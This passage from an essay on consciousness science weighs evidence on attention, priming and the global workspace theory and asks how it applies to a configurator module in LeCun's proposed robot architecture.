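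However, a task that takes most of a person's attention may still leave the little they need to recognise an animal. Dehaene cites a 2012 review by Cohen and colleagues that found no laboratory stimulus that people seemed sure to perceive consciously during a sufficiently demanding task. For example, people concentrating on tracking moving dots can fail to notice an image, and Dehaene suspects that those who do notice it have briefly stopped tracking.

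Part of this disagreement is about words. Koch and Tsuchiya are referring to attention guided by a person's goals. Dehaene uses "attention" for every process that selects among contents, and he suggests that consciousness may itself be the final selection. Awareness without attention is close to impossible under his definition, so the claim that people need attention to be aware of something is less informative than it seems.

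Awareness without top-down attention would also be only weak evidence against GWT-4, because a loud bang can still enter the workspace of a system capable of state-dependent selection. Someone who had permanently lost all top-down attention but remained conscious would be a stronger counterexample.

Mashour and colleagues report that patients with frontal-lobe syndrome or neglect (a failure to notice one side of space) need stronger stimuli to see consciously. These patients remain conscious, which suggests that consciousness doesn't require intact control. But their brain damage spares some top-down attention and often affects the long-range connections that the workspace is supposed to use, so it is hard to tell whether a patient's higher threshold comes from losing control, attention or the workspace itself.

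### From people to a configurator

The hidden cues suggest that a signal could change a configurator's settings without entering the workspace. If a robot's cost module registered a slight electric shock, the configurator might prime perception for hazards while the planner and memory had no information about it. Engineers could weaken the shock until the planner could no longer use it, then check whether the shock still changed the priming. If it did, the fact that the configurator receives inputs from all the other modules would not be evidence that those inputs were globally available.

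The results on conscious instruction suggest a different role for the workspace. A robot might be able to choose between two familiar task sets without a workspace, but need one to assemble a task set from an instruction it had never received before. The configurator would then have to combine information from language, vision and memory. LeCun's open problem of finding new subgoals seems closer to assembling a new task set than to choosing between familiar ones.

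If attention acts on stimuli that people never consciously see, then state-dependent processing is not enough to show that a configurator selects contents for a workspace. The configurator's settings would have to affect the last filter before the workspace.

Working memory makes it harder to count the short-term memory in LeCun's architecture as part of a workspace. This module stores states until the world model retrieves them, so it resembles silent storage in the brain more than conscious content. A stored state would be a better candidate for conscious content once the robot had retrieved it and several modules were using it.

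The evidence on chaining applies least well to machines. A pocket calculator can add 2 to a number and compare the result with 5 without a workspace, and its signals don't fade between operations. Even if people can chain operations only consciously, a configurator running on a digital machine might not need awareness to call on one module after another.

The same difference limits what we can infer about machines from priming. In these experiments, the masking that keeps people from seeing a signal also weakens it. But an engineer could send a full-strength signal only to a robot's configurator. That signal could completely change the robot's behaviour without being globally available, so the small effects in people give no reason to expect small effects in a robot.

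Evidence from patients' deficits is no easier to apply to robots. Suppose engineers removed a robot's configurator and found that the robot now missed faint objects, as some patients with frontal damage do. The robot's perception might have come to depend on the configurator's signals during training, in which case a robot trained without a configurator might see those objects well.
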